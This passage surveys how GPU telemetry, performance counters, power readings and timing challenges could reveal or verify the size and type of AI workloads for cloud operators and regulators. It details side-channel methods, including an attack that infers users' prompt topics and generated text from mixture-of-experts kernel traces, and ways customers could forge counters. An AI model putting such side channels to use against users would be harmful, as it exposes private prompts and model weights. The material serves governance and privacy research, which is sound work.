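| Declaration | True or false | Correct search result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4.8 billion (0.75 times) | True | No solution, so it passes | False positive |
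| At least 8.1 billion (1.25 times) | False | A solution, so it fails | False negative |
| At most 4.8 billion (0.75 times) | False | A solution, so it fails | False negative |
| At most 8.1 billion (1.25 times) | True | No solution, so it passes | False positive |

With 32 layers, a model below 4.8 billion parameters has a hidden size below about 3,547 and loads less than 75.5 MB in the query, key and value step. The real model loads 100.7 MB, a third more than that limit. An inspector who assumed the counter could read more than a third too high would therefore accept a smaller model as a solution and wrongly reject the declaration.

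An inaccurate formula can cause the opposite error. If repeated reads raised the count by 30% and the inspector didn't allow for them, the best fit would be a model with a hidden size of about 4,670 and 8.4 billion parameters. The search would find nothing below 8.1 billion, so the false claim of at least 8.1 billion would pass.

The minimum-size tests cover several configurations of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on two consumer GPUs, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5080, and one data-center GPU, the H100. The maximum-size test is narrower, with 14 recordings of one layer shape that has a hidden size of 1,024, an inner feed-forward width of 4,096 and a batch of four. The recordings differ in how the program divides the layers into matrix multiplications. At this size, one attention matrix takes up 2.1 MB at 16 bits, a sixteenth of the matrix in the example.

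A maximum is also harder to establish in principle than a minimum. The inspector can confirm a minimum by finding enough weights, but confirming a maximum requires accounting for every matrix multiplication, because any unexplained one could belong to the model.

The repository's instructions define both kinds of error but give no rate for either. Rahman and Tajdari report 87 to 93% accuracy for Wave, but they describe the task as separating families of inference workloads. That is different from testing a size limit, so the figure can't serve as an error rate for the four cases in the table.

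### Assumptions about the design

The inspector needs a formula that fits the type of model. Suppose a model has a hidden size of 4,096 and four attention heads share each set of keys and values. The key and value matrices then each have 1,024 columns instead of 4,096, and the query, key and value step loads 50.3 MB. An inspector who assumed three full matrices would infer a hidden size of 2,896 and half the true number of parameters. The inspector could catch the mistake by checking the output matrix of the attention step, which is still 4,096 × 4,096 and takes up 33.6 MB.

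Mixture-of-experts models are a more serious problem, because most of their parameters are outside attention. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 61 layers and a hidden size of 7,168, the 12Lh² rule gives about 38 billion parameters, but the true total is 671 billion. Counting the bytes loaded for the experts helps only if the batch is large enough to use them all. With a single sequence, an inspector watching one step would see roughly the parameters used for one token, which *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) puts at about 37 billion.

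When a model is split among several GPUs, the inspector must also know which pieces belong together. For example, if eight GPUs divide the 33.6 MB matrix equally, each loads 4.2 MB. The tests in sept-usc's instructions don't include this arrangement, although the largest language models need it.

### A minimum for users, a maximum for regulators

People who pay for access to a large model usually can't see which model the provider runs, and the provider could save money by answering with a smaller one. The minimum-size check is meant to catch this, while a maximum-size check could help a regulator enforce a limit on model size.

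Users have few good alternatives. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* finds that software-only tests for a substituted model are unreliable. Statistical tests on the text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions. Other tests use the probabilities the model gives to each word, but these vary slightly from run to run in real services. The paper recommends trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can prove cryptographically which model is running. Such proof is stronger evidence than a size check, because two different models of the same size can produce the same counts.

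A model's minimum size can also be estimated from text alone. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gives a model fragments of well-known works, such as classical literature and religious texts, and observes its next-token predictions. Almost every large training collection contains these works, so the amount a model has memorized can support a conservative lower bound on its size. The method needs no hardware access, but it can't set an upper bound.

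Wave's counters give more direct evidence of size, provided that they are genuine. A paying user cannot easily verify this, because the provider usually controls the machine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log or other tamper-evident way to monitor its use. The user would therefore have to trust the provider's readings or rely on an independent inspector who controls how they are collected.

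### The cost of profiling every kernel

Wave collects its counters with Nsight Compute, which has to run each kernel repeatedly. Rahman and Tajdari report an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300%, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. A service that normally produces a token every 20 milliseconds would need between 0.26 and 1.08 seconds per token. To serve the same users under constant profiling, an operator would need 13 to 54 times as many GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari note that Nsight Compute is designed for debugging kernels, not for production monitoring.

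sept-usc's instructions describe how to measure the overhead on all three GPUs but don't quote a percentage, so they don't independently confirm this range. They compare an ordinary run with two profiled ones. In one, the profiler records a single timing measurement, and in the other it records everything that Wave needs. The difference between the profiled runs would show how much of the slowdown comes from the number of counters and how much from running the profiler at all.

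The measurements use hyperfine, which times whole commands. If the timed command includes starting PyTorch and loading the model, which the profiler slows down less, the percentage will understate how much the profiler slows inference.

Occasional checks would add much less overhead. Wave's minimum-size check needs the counters from only one generated token. If an operator could turn on the profiler for one step in 10,000, the average overhead would fall to between 0.12% and 0.53%, assuming that switching it on and off took no extra time. At 20 milliseconds per step, there would be a check about every three minutes, and the affected users would see a pause of up to about a second. Each check would cover only the model running at that moment.

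Without performance counters, an observer can still use run time to set a rougher maximum on model size. *Entries for July 14, 2026* explains that a generation step can't be faster than the time needed to load the weights from memory, however small the batch. Suppose an H200 completes a step in 5 milliseconds. At its peak memory speed of 4.8 TB per second, it can load at most 24 GB in that time, enough for 12 billion parameters at 16 bits or 48 billion at 4 bits. This limit holds for a model that uses all its weights in every step and runs on one GPU. Run time gives no minimum, because a small model can also take 5 milliseconds if it has a large KV cache or runs on inefficient software.

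### Mapping the contents of GPU memory

A project described on an online forum collects far more detailed information than Wave. It uses NVBit, a tool that inserts instructions into a program's kernels, to record the memory addresses the kernels read and write. A small neural network then uses these records to identify which parts of GPU memory hold the feed-forward weights, the KV cache and other data.

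The researchers couldn't store every memory access because a modern GPU makes far too many, so they kept running totals for each 4 KB page of memory, such as the number of writes. But an 80 GB GPU has about 20 million pages, and storing 60 totals of 8 bytes for each page would take almost 10 GB. They therefore used count-min sketches, compact tables that give approximate totals in much less space.

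The neural network was trained on about 1,000 generated inference programs with different architectures, model sizes and batch sizes. It correctly labeled 95% of the pages in programs it had not seen, compared with about 33% for always choosing the most common label.

Such a map could solve the problem of reserved memory, which makes small and large models look alike under vLLM. An observer could add up the pages that contain weights and ignore the cache. The errors would still matter, since 5% of an 80 GB GPU is 4 GB, or 2 billion parameters at 16 bits. Mistakes in opposite directions would partly cancel out, though.

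The method is much more intrusive than reading counters, because the observer has to modify the customer's kernels while they run. The map also shows where the weights are, so someone with access to the GPU's memory could use it to find and copy them. The totals that Wave collects would not make this possible.

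## Which signals a cloud operator has in ordinary service

A cloud operator doesn't automatically have the records that the studies used. Memory use, utilization, kernel traces and performance counters normally come through the GPU driver, the software an operating system uses to control the GPU. Whoever runs the driver can read them. Power and temperature can also reach the operator without going through the driver.

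Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that every provider can access at least its billing records and basic technical data on how its hardware is used. They expect this to be enough to recognize large training runs and estimate how much computation a customer used. Learning finer details, such as the type of training data, would require access to the customer's code and data. How much technical data an operator has depends mostly on the type of service.

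### Four types of service

In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets an entire server and installs its own operating system and driver, so the operator has no device counters unless the customer runs an agent, a small monitoring program that sends readings out. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes such an agent for machines enrolled in the company's Fleet Intelligence service. It reports used and free GPU memory, clock speeds, memory errors, and the driver and CUDA versions. The versions would help an operator match kernels to known models. The agent also reports "reserved" memory, but this covers only what the system sets aside for the driver, so the empty part of a vLLM cache would still count as used.

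A virtual machine with a whole GPU is similar in this respect, although the operator runs the host computer. The hypervisor, which creates the virtual machines, assigns a physical GPU to one of them (pass-through). *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that only the driver inside that virtual machine can then access the GPU. The *Secure AI Operations Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) adds that the host typically has only a stub driver, which hides the GPU from the host's operating system. If the operator installed the full driver and it took control of the GPU, the customer could no longer use it. Running nvidia-smi on the host would therefore give the operator no readings for the rented GPU.

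AMD's monitoring software may give operators more signals. Its *List of Available Metrics* has separate columns for bare metal and hypervisors, so AMD supports at least some readings outside the customer's virtual machine.

Pass-through alone doesn't protect the customer's data from the operator. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that an administrator on the host can normally read the GPU's control registers and memory over the PCIe bus. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) warn in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that a provider with access to the hypervisor can read a language model's weights. An operator who read the weights could count the parameters directly, without side channels, but inspecting a customer's data is not part of ordinary service.

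In a managed cluster, the customer supplies containers, which are packaged programs that share the host machine's operating system and driver. The operator usually runs the operating system and driver, so it can read device counters without the customer's help. Cluster software can also log these counters automatically. Omnia, a toolkit for running clusters, uses NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) to collect metrics from the driver on every machine. It collects them every 10 seconds by default, according to Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*.

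Omnia's default interval of 10 seconds is long compared with the intervals in the studies. Rahman and Tajdari's 30-second windows had about 30 readings per counter, while Omnia's default would give three. The TX-Gaia recordings had about nine readings per second. A 10-second log would still record the level of memory use well, but an operator who wanted to classify jobs would probably have to shorten the interval.

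In a managed inference or training service, the operator runs the driver and often the program that serves or trains the model. If a customer uploads a model to the operator's serving program, the operator has the architecture and doesn't need to infer it, because the program needs the number and dimensions of the layers to run the model. The methods in the studies matter when the customer brings its own program in a container, which puts the operator in the same position as in a managed cluster.

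### Activity ratios and kernel traces

An operator who runs the driver can also collect readings that are more detailed than ordinary device counters but less detailed than a kernel trace. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* describes three: the share of time the GPU's processors are active, the share its matrix units are active, and the share its main memory is moving data. These readings come from the hardware's performance counters and cover the whole GPU rather than single kernels. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVML interface that provides more and better data than nvidia-smi without the additional software DCGM needs.

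The memory ratio could tighten the limit on model size inferred from run time. If an H200 completes a generation step every 10 milliseconds, it can load at most 48 GB per step at peak memory speed. If its memory is moving data only half the time, the limit falls to 24 GB. The operator would still need to know how long each step takes.

Kernel traces are harder to get, even for an operator who runs the driver. NVIDIA's profiling library, CUPTI, can record only kernels that run in the same context as the profiler (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *ShadowScope*). A context is the environment that the driver sets up for one program on the GPU. A profiler started as a separate program would therefore miss the customer's kernels, so the operator would have to load it into the customer's program. In a managed cluster the operator could probably do this, because it controls how containers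 start, but the customer might notice the extra library or the slowdown. On bare metal or in a virtual machine, the customer would have to run the profiler.

After the 2018 attack, NVIDIA restricted performance counters to administrators, so a spy with an ordinary account can't read them. In a managed cluster, the operator is the administrator, so the rule doesn't limit it. In a bare-metal rental or a virtual machine, the customer is the administrator and can profile its own job, while the operator can't. Almusaddar and colleagues say that many systems disable software access to the counters because of the risk of leaks. A tool such as Wave would not work on those systems.

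### The server's management controller

Most data-center servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. It has its own memory and network connection, so technicians can monitor, update or restart a server whatever its main operating system is doing. The operator normally keeps control of it, even when a customer controls the rest of the server.

Redfish is a standard interface for communicating with these controllers. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* lists the readings that the company's power-management software gets through it. These include each GPU's average power on DGX H100 and H200 servers, and each GPU's current power, temperature and total energy use on DGX B200 and GB200 systems. An operator can calculate average power from two readings of the energy total. If it rises from 12,000 to 18,000 joules in ten seconds, the GPU drew an average of 600 watts.

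None of the listed readings shows memory use, utilization or kernels. The list covers only what one NVIDIA program needs, so a controller may be able to report more. But NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* mentions a similar set for the DGX B300, with thermal, power and cooling sensors, health logs and GPU power limits. Google's public code for management controllers includes a GB200 file with temperature sensors for the GPUs and their memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that controllers can normally reach performance counters too, but don't specify which ones.

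On bare metal and with pass-through, an operator has both readings that Chaudhuri and colleagues used to identify transformers. It has only two of the nine that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training, and it has no reading of memory use.

The power readings may also be coarser than those in the studies. Chaudhuri and colleagues took about seven readings per second, whereas the H100 figure is an average over a period that NVIDIA's list doesn't specify. Averaging over ten seconds would remove most of the short steps in their traces, but the overall power level and how fast the GPU warms up would still be visible.

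### GPU partitions

Partitioning a GPU with MIG makes some of the operator's readings less informative, because power and temperature readings still cover the whole GPU. If two customers share a GPU that draws 300 watts, the reading doesn't show how much each of them used. Memory is easier to attribute because each partition has its own share. Partitions matter mainly for small models, since a large language model needs at least one whole GPU.

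### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is a much stronger barrier, because it treats the operator as a possible attacker. The customer's virtual machine runs in memory that the CPU encrypts with keys the host never has, and data travels to the GPU over an encrypted link. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the protection covers weights, activations, the KV cache, prompts and generated text, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). It also covers traffic between GPUs, which the older Hopper generation leaves unencrypted in its eight-GPU mode.

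The GPU has to work on unencrypted data, so a firewall blocks the host from accessing a protected region of the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues describe how the customer can check the GPU before using it. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and configuration, and the customer compares the report with reference values from NVIDIA.

Confidential mode removes most of the signals used in the earlier studies. NVIDIA disables performance counters because someone could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. They are available in a separate development mode, which keeps the encryption but is meant for programmers profiling their own code. Firewalls also block developer tools such as Nsight Systems. Neither MPS nor MIG works in confidential mode, and pass-through gives the GPU to a single virtual machine, so another customer's spy program can't share it.

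Gu and colleagues measured how much of an H100 remains visible to the host. They read the 16 MB range of addresses that contains the GPU's control registers four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the fields returned values. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero and 1,042 fields, or 0.02%, still returned values. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of the registers contain, so it is unclear whether those 1,042 fields could help identify a model.

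The management controller also loses access. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU blocks every path to customer data and reduces the others to an "anonymous card health-only level of detail". They don't list the remaining readings, but these probably include some power and temperature data, because the operator has to cool its servers and stay within the limits of its power supply. Even without the GPU's own sensors, the operator could measure the power of the whole server.

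NVIDIA advised Chaudhuri and colleagues to turn such readings off in sensitive uses, and its advice covered confidential computing as well as MIG. In the same reply, the company said it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. The reply suggests that confidential mode did not turn the readings off automatically at the time. Disabling them inside virtual machines would protect customers from one another, but an operator might still have readings from the management controller.

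Encrypted traffic can also reveal some information. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor, but Gu and colleagues found that most of the metadata remains readable, so the host can follow the commands' progress. They also found that transfers of 4,096 bytes between the driver and this processor took noticeably longer than transfers of 8 to 256 bytes. They did not try to infer a model's architecture from either signal.

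The volume of traffic might be a better guide to model size. In the usual setup, weights pass through a buffer in memory that the host can read. NVIDIA's encryption hides their values but hardly changes their length. An operator who counted the bytes while a model was loading might see about 16 GB for 8 billion parameters at 16 bits. This estimate is an inference from the design rather than an experimental result. Gu and colleagues could not fully examine how CUDA moves a program's data, because that software is closed-source. Counting the bytes would take deliberate effort, so it isn't a routine signal.

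Many customers don't yet use this protection. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% said their organization used confidential computing in production and another 57% said theirs was piloting or testing it. The figures cover confidential computing in general, so the share that uses it on GPUs may be lower.

### Readings from a driver the customer controls

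On bare metal and in a virtual machine, an agent depends on a driver that the customer controls. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues warn that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. A customer with a 60 GB model could alter the software to report 20 GB in use. The operator can check some readings against the management controller, since a GPU that reports 0% utilization but draws 600 watts is clearly not idle. But power draw would not expose the false memory reading, because it depends mainly on how much work the GPU does, not on how much data it stores.

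Monfared and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't rely on counters. A challenger sends the GPU a problem that it could not have prepared for, checks the answer and measures the response time. They built four tests:

- **Hash puzzle:** The GPU tries many inputs until one produces a hash, a scrambled number, below a set target. The time depends partly on luck, so the challenger has to average many rounds.
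- **Sequential puzzle:** The GPU repeatedly squares large numbers. Each step needs the previous result, which makes the time much more predictable.
- **Matrix puzzle:** The GPU multiplies matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. This occupies its matrix units, which also do most of the arithmetic in a language model.
- **Memory test:** The GPU computes a hash from a large block of random data that the challenger placed in its memory beforehand.

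The three puzzles detect other work because that work competes with them for the same parts of the chip. On a T4, a language model with 7 billion parameters delayed the hash puzzle more than a model with 1.1 billion did. On an H100, larger models also caused longer delays in the matrix puzzle. However, the delays don't measure model size, because a small model with a large batch can also keep a GPU busy.

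The memory test is more closely related to model size. On the H100, the block of random data took up 60 GB. Random data can't be compressed, so a customer couldn't shrink the block to save space. The challenger waited a random time of up to two minutes, then sent new random numbers for the GPU to combine with the data in the block. If the block had moved to the host's memory, the GPU had to fetch the data over the slower PCIe bus, and the answer took more than 350 milliseconds longer. When Monfared and colleagues ran a model with 72 billion parameters on the same GPU, part of the block no longer fitted, and the challenger detected this from the delay.

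A GPU that passes this test has little memory left for a model. An 80 GB H100 that holds the 60 GB block has 20 GB left, enough for at most 10 billion parameters at 16 bits or 40 billion at 4 bits. This limit assumes all the model's weights are on that GPU. A regulator could choose the size of the block to enforce a particular limit. But a 60 GB block takes up three quarters of the GPU's memory, so an operator could not use it to measure an ordinary job that needs the whole GPU.

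In ten-minute trials beside running language models, the memory test had almost no effect on power or the speed of text generation. The three puzzles ran continuously, used more power and slowed the models noticeably. Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds for any of the tests or measure how often they give a wrong result. Their design for the memory test can also include a calculation whose rounding errors are specific to a GPU model. This would prevent a customer from forwarding the test to a different GPU model, but not to another GPU of the same model.

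### Access by type of service

The table below applies to NVIDIA GPUs. "With an agent" means additional software has to run on the machine. The customer has to install it on bare metal and in virtual machines, but the operator can usually install it in the managed services. For the last two rows, the agent is a profiler inside the customer's program. The last column describes a virtual machine in full confidential mode.

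| Signal | Bare metal | Virtual machine with a whole GPU | Managed cluster | Managed inference or training | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and temperature | Routine | Routine | Routine | Routine | Probably routine, in less detail |
| Memory use and utilization | With an agent | With an agent | Routine | Routine | With an agent, unless disabled |
| Activity ratios for the whole GPU | With an agent | With an agent | Routine, if counters are enabled | Routine, if counters are enabled | Probably unavailable |
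| Kernel summaries and traces | With an agent | With an agent | With an agent | With an agent | Unavailable |
| Performance counters for each kernel | With an agent | With an agent | With an agent | With an agent | Unavailable |

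## What the cases share and where they differ

An operator with the right access could use several of the methods from the earlier studies, but the methods' success rates measure different things. In the table, "candidate set" means the fixed list of models or classes that a classifier can output.

| Study | Signal | Access needed | Question answered | Candidate set | Largest model tested | Result |
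|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naghibijouybari and colleagues | The spy's own performance counters | Program on the same GPU | Size of one input layer | Sizes in the training data | One small network | F1 score of 86.6% |
| Wei and colleagues | The spy's counters after context switches | Program on the same GPU, old driver | Layers and their settings | None | VGG16, 138 million parameters | Two simple networks reconstructed with high precision |
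| Kim and colleagues | Length of the victim's turns | Program on the same GPU | Which known image network | 20 networks | A VGG network, under 150 million | F1 score of 94 to 95% |
| Hu and colleagues | Run time and data volume of each kernel | Physical access or a profiler | Order of layers | None | VGG19, 144 million | Error rate of 1.7 to 14.4% |
| Yan and colleagues | Cache accesses | Program on the same CPU | Matrix dimensions | None | VGG-16, 138 million | 16 to 1,936 possible versions of VGG-16 left |
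| Anwar and colleagues | Kernel summary | Profiler | Which known model | 60 models in the main test | Under 1 billion | 100%, or 58 to 75% on another GPU or framework |
| Tang and colleagues | Seven device counters | Driver | Which known network | 26 classes | BERT, at most about 340 million | 93% in the middle of a job |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Power and temperature | Ordinary account on the same GPU | Family, heads and layers of a known model | 8 language models | 3 billion | 89% for the family |
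| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine device counters | Driver | Training or not | Two answers | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 98.2% |
| sept-usc | Performance counters for each kernel | Profiler | Above or below a declared size | None | Versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen | No error rate in the code repository |

All four studies that worked without a list of candidate models used readings that could separate single layers, kernels or matrix multiplications. Readings for the whole GPU have only identified known models or the type of job. The nearest exception is Patwari and colleagues' classifier, which assigned unseen image networks to one of eight known families. The magnetic sensor and the antenna used to reconstruct unlisted networks were outside the chip, but they were fast enough to distinguish one operation from the next.

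Coarse readings can identify known models because there are few candidates. Choosing among 26 classes takes about five yes-or-no answers, since 2⁵ is 32. Yan and colleagues started with 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible versions of ResNet-50, and choosing among those takes about 155 answers. A classifier with a list of known models needs only a few answers from the GPU readings, because the researchers supplied the rest of the information when they recorded those models.

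By this measure, estimating a parameter count also takes little information. Between 100 million and 1 trillion parameters there are only about 50 steps of 20%, so six yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right one. The estimate is still difficult because power, run time and memory use also depend on the number of tokens, so one reading fits many model sizes. Counts for each kernel can separate the effects of model size and token count.

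The cases in the table also differ in scale. The largest model anyone identified had 3 billion parameters, while the largest in the training-or-inference test had more than 200 times as many. There is good evidence that device counters can separate training from inference for very large models, but almost none that they can tell one very large model from another.

### Closed candidate sets

A candidate set is closed when every model in the test is also in the training data. Accuracy then measures how closely a second run of a model resembles the first, not how well the classifier would handle a model it has never seen.

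Chaudhuri and colleagues have a reasonable argument for using a closed set. They observe that the most popular transformers on Hugging Face share a small number of core settings, and they trained their classifiers to detect those settings. Many customers run public models, and fine-tuning normally leaves the layers unchanged. Anwar and colleagues could still identify image networks after retraining them for a different task.

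Accuracy falls quickly when some customers run their own models, which aren't on the classifier's list. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 jobs use listed models and the classifier correctly identifies 89% of those, or 267. It also assigns a listed model to each of the other 700 jobs, and all of those answers are wrong, so only 27% of its answers are right. The classifier's probabilities may not reveal the problem, because they only measure how likely each listed model is relative to the others.

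A classifier that names the wrong model could still be useful if that model is about the right size. Researchers could test this by removing one model at a time from the training data and comparing its true size with that of the model the classifier chooses instead. The accuracy of the size estimate would be limited by how close in size the listed models are. Without T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters, the nearest T5 models on Chaudhuri and colleagues' list have about 220 million and 3 billion, so even the closer one would be off by a factor of about 3.5.

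Splitting a model across several GPUs causes a different problem, because each GPU's share can resemble a smaller model. A 32-layer model with a hidden size of 8,192 has 25.8 billion parameters by the 12Lh² rule. If every matrix is divided equally among four GPUs, each GPU holds 6.4 billion parameters, the same number as a GPU running a whole 32-layer model with a hidden size of 4,096. It also does about the same amount of arithmetic for the same number of tokens. A classifier trained only on single-GPU models could easily mistake the large model for the small one.

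The operator knows which GPUs a customer rents and could add up their readings, but it would also need recordings of models divided among GPUs in each possible way. Eight GPUs can split every matrix eight ways, take an eighth of the layers each, or combine the two methods. The split changes the matrix shapes or the number of layers on each GPU, which changes the kernels and call counts in a summary. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 152 runs of sharded training with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but used the recordings to detect training, not to identify the models.

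Different measurements of a mixture-of-experts model can reflect different sizes. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 16.4 billion parameters but uses only 2.8 billion for each token. Memory use reflects the total, while arithmetic reflects the number used per token. A classifier that was trained on ordinary models and relied on power might therefore choose a model about six times too small.

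The amount of data that a mixture-of-experts model loads grows with batch size. DeepSeek-V2 Lite chooses 6 of 64 experts per layer for each token. If the choices were random, a batch of 16 tokens would use about 51 of the 64, so the GPU would load more than eight times as much expert data as for one token. An ordinary model loads about the same weights in both cases. The choice of experts also depends on what the text is about, which matters for users' privacy.

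### Are device counters private?

Rahman and Tajdari call device counters privacy-preserving because a monitor that reads them doesn't have to inspect weights, training data or hyperparameters, which would raise legal, practical and ethical objections. A regulator who wants to know whether a GPU is training a model needs only a yes-or-no answer.

But Chaudhuri and colleagues used two of the same counters to infer the numbers of layers and attention heads, which are hyperparameters. The two papers disagree about whether collecting the readings is safe, though they don't directly contradict each other, since a monitor can infer a setting without reading it.

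Rahman and Tajdari have a good case. Their monitor reads the counters once a second, whereas Chaudhuri and colleagues took seven readings a second. Chaudhuri and colleagues also identified only models they had recorded beforehand, so they didn't show that power readings expose a secret design. Neither study suggests that an observer could recover weights or training data from the counters. An operator could also run the classifier on the customer's machine, keep the result and delete the readings.

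But sampling once a second would still capture the information that Chaudhuri and colleagues used. Two minutes of sampling would give 120 readings of each counter, enough to record the average power and how fast the GPU warms up. Rahman and Tajdari's monitor collects seven more counters, including memory use. The choice of a public model can be commercially sensitive too, for instance if a company doesn't want competitors to know which one its product uses. If an operator keeps its logs, someone could later apply a better classifier to them.

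Rahman and Tajdari's recordings could directly test the claim of privacy. They include inference runs of Qwen-2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. A researcher could train a classifier to estimate size from some of these models and test it on the rest. If the classifier failed, the claim would be much stronger.

The two sides also have different observers in mind. Chaudhuri and colleagues want to protect customers from one another. They suggest that only administrators be allowed to read power and temperature, while ordinary users could still see utilization and memory use. This would not restrict an operator that is the administrator. It would also leave a leak between customers, because Naghibijouybari and colleagues identified websites from changes in memory use alone. Chaudhuri and colleagues also suggest that the customer prepare several altered versions of a model, by pruning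 it or training smaller copies, and pick one at random for each inference. That could hide the design from an operator as well, but the customer would have to create and store all the versions.

Some supporters of monitoring share the privacy concern. Heim and colleagues, who want cloud providers to help enforce AI rules, warn that some technical metadata could expose details of a customer's data. They recommend that providers' terms of service clearly explain how data is collected, stored and used. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2025) that hardware monitoring could also allow unreasonable surveillance of individuals who use the chips legitimately. *Penrose* (2025) presents a way to profile GPUs in ordinary use while preserving privacy, which suggests that engineers also treat performance data as sensitive.

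On present evidence, device counters reveal little about a model's weights or training data, but they can sometimes reveal which known model is running. It is not yet known whether they also reveal the size of an unknown model. Records of individual kernels pose a more serious risk.

### What kernel records reveal about users

Ding and colleagues showed that an observer can sometimes infer the subject of a user's prompt from how a mixture-of-experts model processes it. In the software they studied, each layer sorts the prompt's tokens by expert and then runs the experts one after another. The number of tokens an expert receives is its load. Two prompts of equal length can produce different loads because the choice of experts depends on the text.

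Ding and colleagues compared prompts about different illnesses to check how much expert loads vary with the subject of the prompt. Of the 1,664 experts in DeepSeek-V2 Lite (64 in each of 26 layers), 353 had significantly different loads between prompts about the common cold and prompts about hemophilia, and 85 had significantly different loads between prompts about liver cancer and prompts about colon cancer.

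On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, they measured the loads with NVIDIA's profiler Nsight. One small kernel runs once for each expert and uses more threads when the expert has more tokens, so the thread counts show the loads. The measured and true loads had a correlation of 0.993. The attack then had three steps:

1. The attacker ran the model on prompts with known subjects and recorded the true loads inside the program. Ding and colleagues used 8,000 such recordings.
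2. A classifier learned which loads went with each of 116 illnesses.
3. The attacker measured the loads for a victim's prompt with Nsight, and the classifier named the illness.

With short prompts that followed a known template, the classifier identified the right illness 99.8% of the time, compared with 0.9% for random guessing. The template made the task much easier because the rest of the prompt hardly changed. For free-form prompts, accuracy was 56.5% with short texts and 68.8% with longer ones. The free-form figures come from loads recorded inside the program, so an attacker using Nsight might do slightly worse.

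The model's design also affected accuracy. Accuracy on TinyMixtral, a small model with only four experts per layer, was 47.3% for short templated prompts and 9.5% for short free-form ones. Each of its four large experts handles many subjects, so an expert's load is weaker evidence of any one subject.

Ding and colleagues also reconstructed the text that the model generated, getting 82.5% of the tokens right on the GPU. After each token, their spy program timed its access to parts of memory that held different experts, without using Nsight. A fast access meant that the GPU's address cache, the TLB, still held the location, so the model had probably just used that expert.

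It is unclear how often an attacker could get the kernel records. Ding and colleagues state that Nsight doesn't need administrator rights, while Chaudhuri and colleagues write that newer GPUs often disable performance counters or restrict them to administrators. Both could be right, because the number of threads comes from the launch record in a kernel trace, not from a hardware counter. An operator that can load a profiler into a customer's program would have access to the records either way.

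The attack would also be harder against a model in ordinary service. A busy service combines prompts from several users in one batch, which would mix their loads. Some serving software also runs all the experts in a single launch, so a trace would have no separate thread count for each expert. The largest model in the study had 16.4 billion parameters, and the attacker had an exact copy of it.

Even so, the records that can reveal an unknown model's size can also expose its users' text, at least when the model is a mixture of experts. A model without experts uses the same weights for every prompt, so it doesn't have this particular leak. An operator can't be sure which kind of model a customer runs before collecting some data, but it could reduce the risk by adding up the counts over many tokens and users before storing them. Device counters read once a second are far too slow to separate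 the experts.

### What a rule has to measure

Heim and colleagues say the two properties of a large job that matter most to regulators are whether it is training or inference and how much computation it uses. They interviewed six cloud providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that providers often collect the necessary readings already, to improve their services. They also warn that a 5% error rate could be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of a false report to a regulator.

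Checking a model's architecture is harder. Heim and colleagues expect it to almost always require knowledge of the customer's code or data. The studies of known models and sept-usc's size check are partial exceptions. But identification needs a list of known models and the size check needs a profiler, so a provider couldn't use either to check an arbitrary private model from the data it already holds.

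Reuel and colleagues list classifying workloads and verifying compute workloads as separate open problems. They treat classification as part of assessing what a system does, while verification means testing a claim someone has made about it. Rahman and Tajdari's results are substantial progress on classifying undisguised jobs. Verification is less advanced because a customer who makes a false claim also has a reason to disguise the work.

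Current legal thresholds are based on computation rather than parameter count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US order also set computation-based reporting thresholds, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari adds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

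An operator could make a rough check without knowing the size of the model. Suppose that a customer rents 1,024 H100s for 30 days and uses them at 40% of their peak speed, which is 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic. The total is

1,024 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁴ operations.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2.5 trillion tokens takes the same total as one with 7 billion trained on 25 trillion. Both totals are about a tenth of the EU threshold, and the operator doesn't need to know which model the customer trained to compare the run with that threshold. For a mixture of experts, the calculation uses only the parameters active for each token, but this doesn't change the total, which the operator gets from the hardware.

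The rental record alone is enough to rule out a breach in this case, so the operator doesn't need to know the 40%. At full speed for the whole month, the GPUs would perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers would double that to 5.2 × 10²⁴, which is still below 10²⁵.

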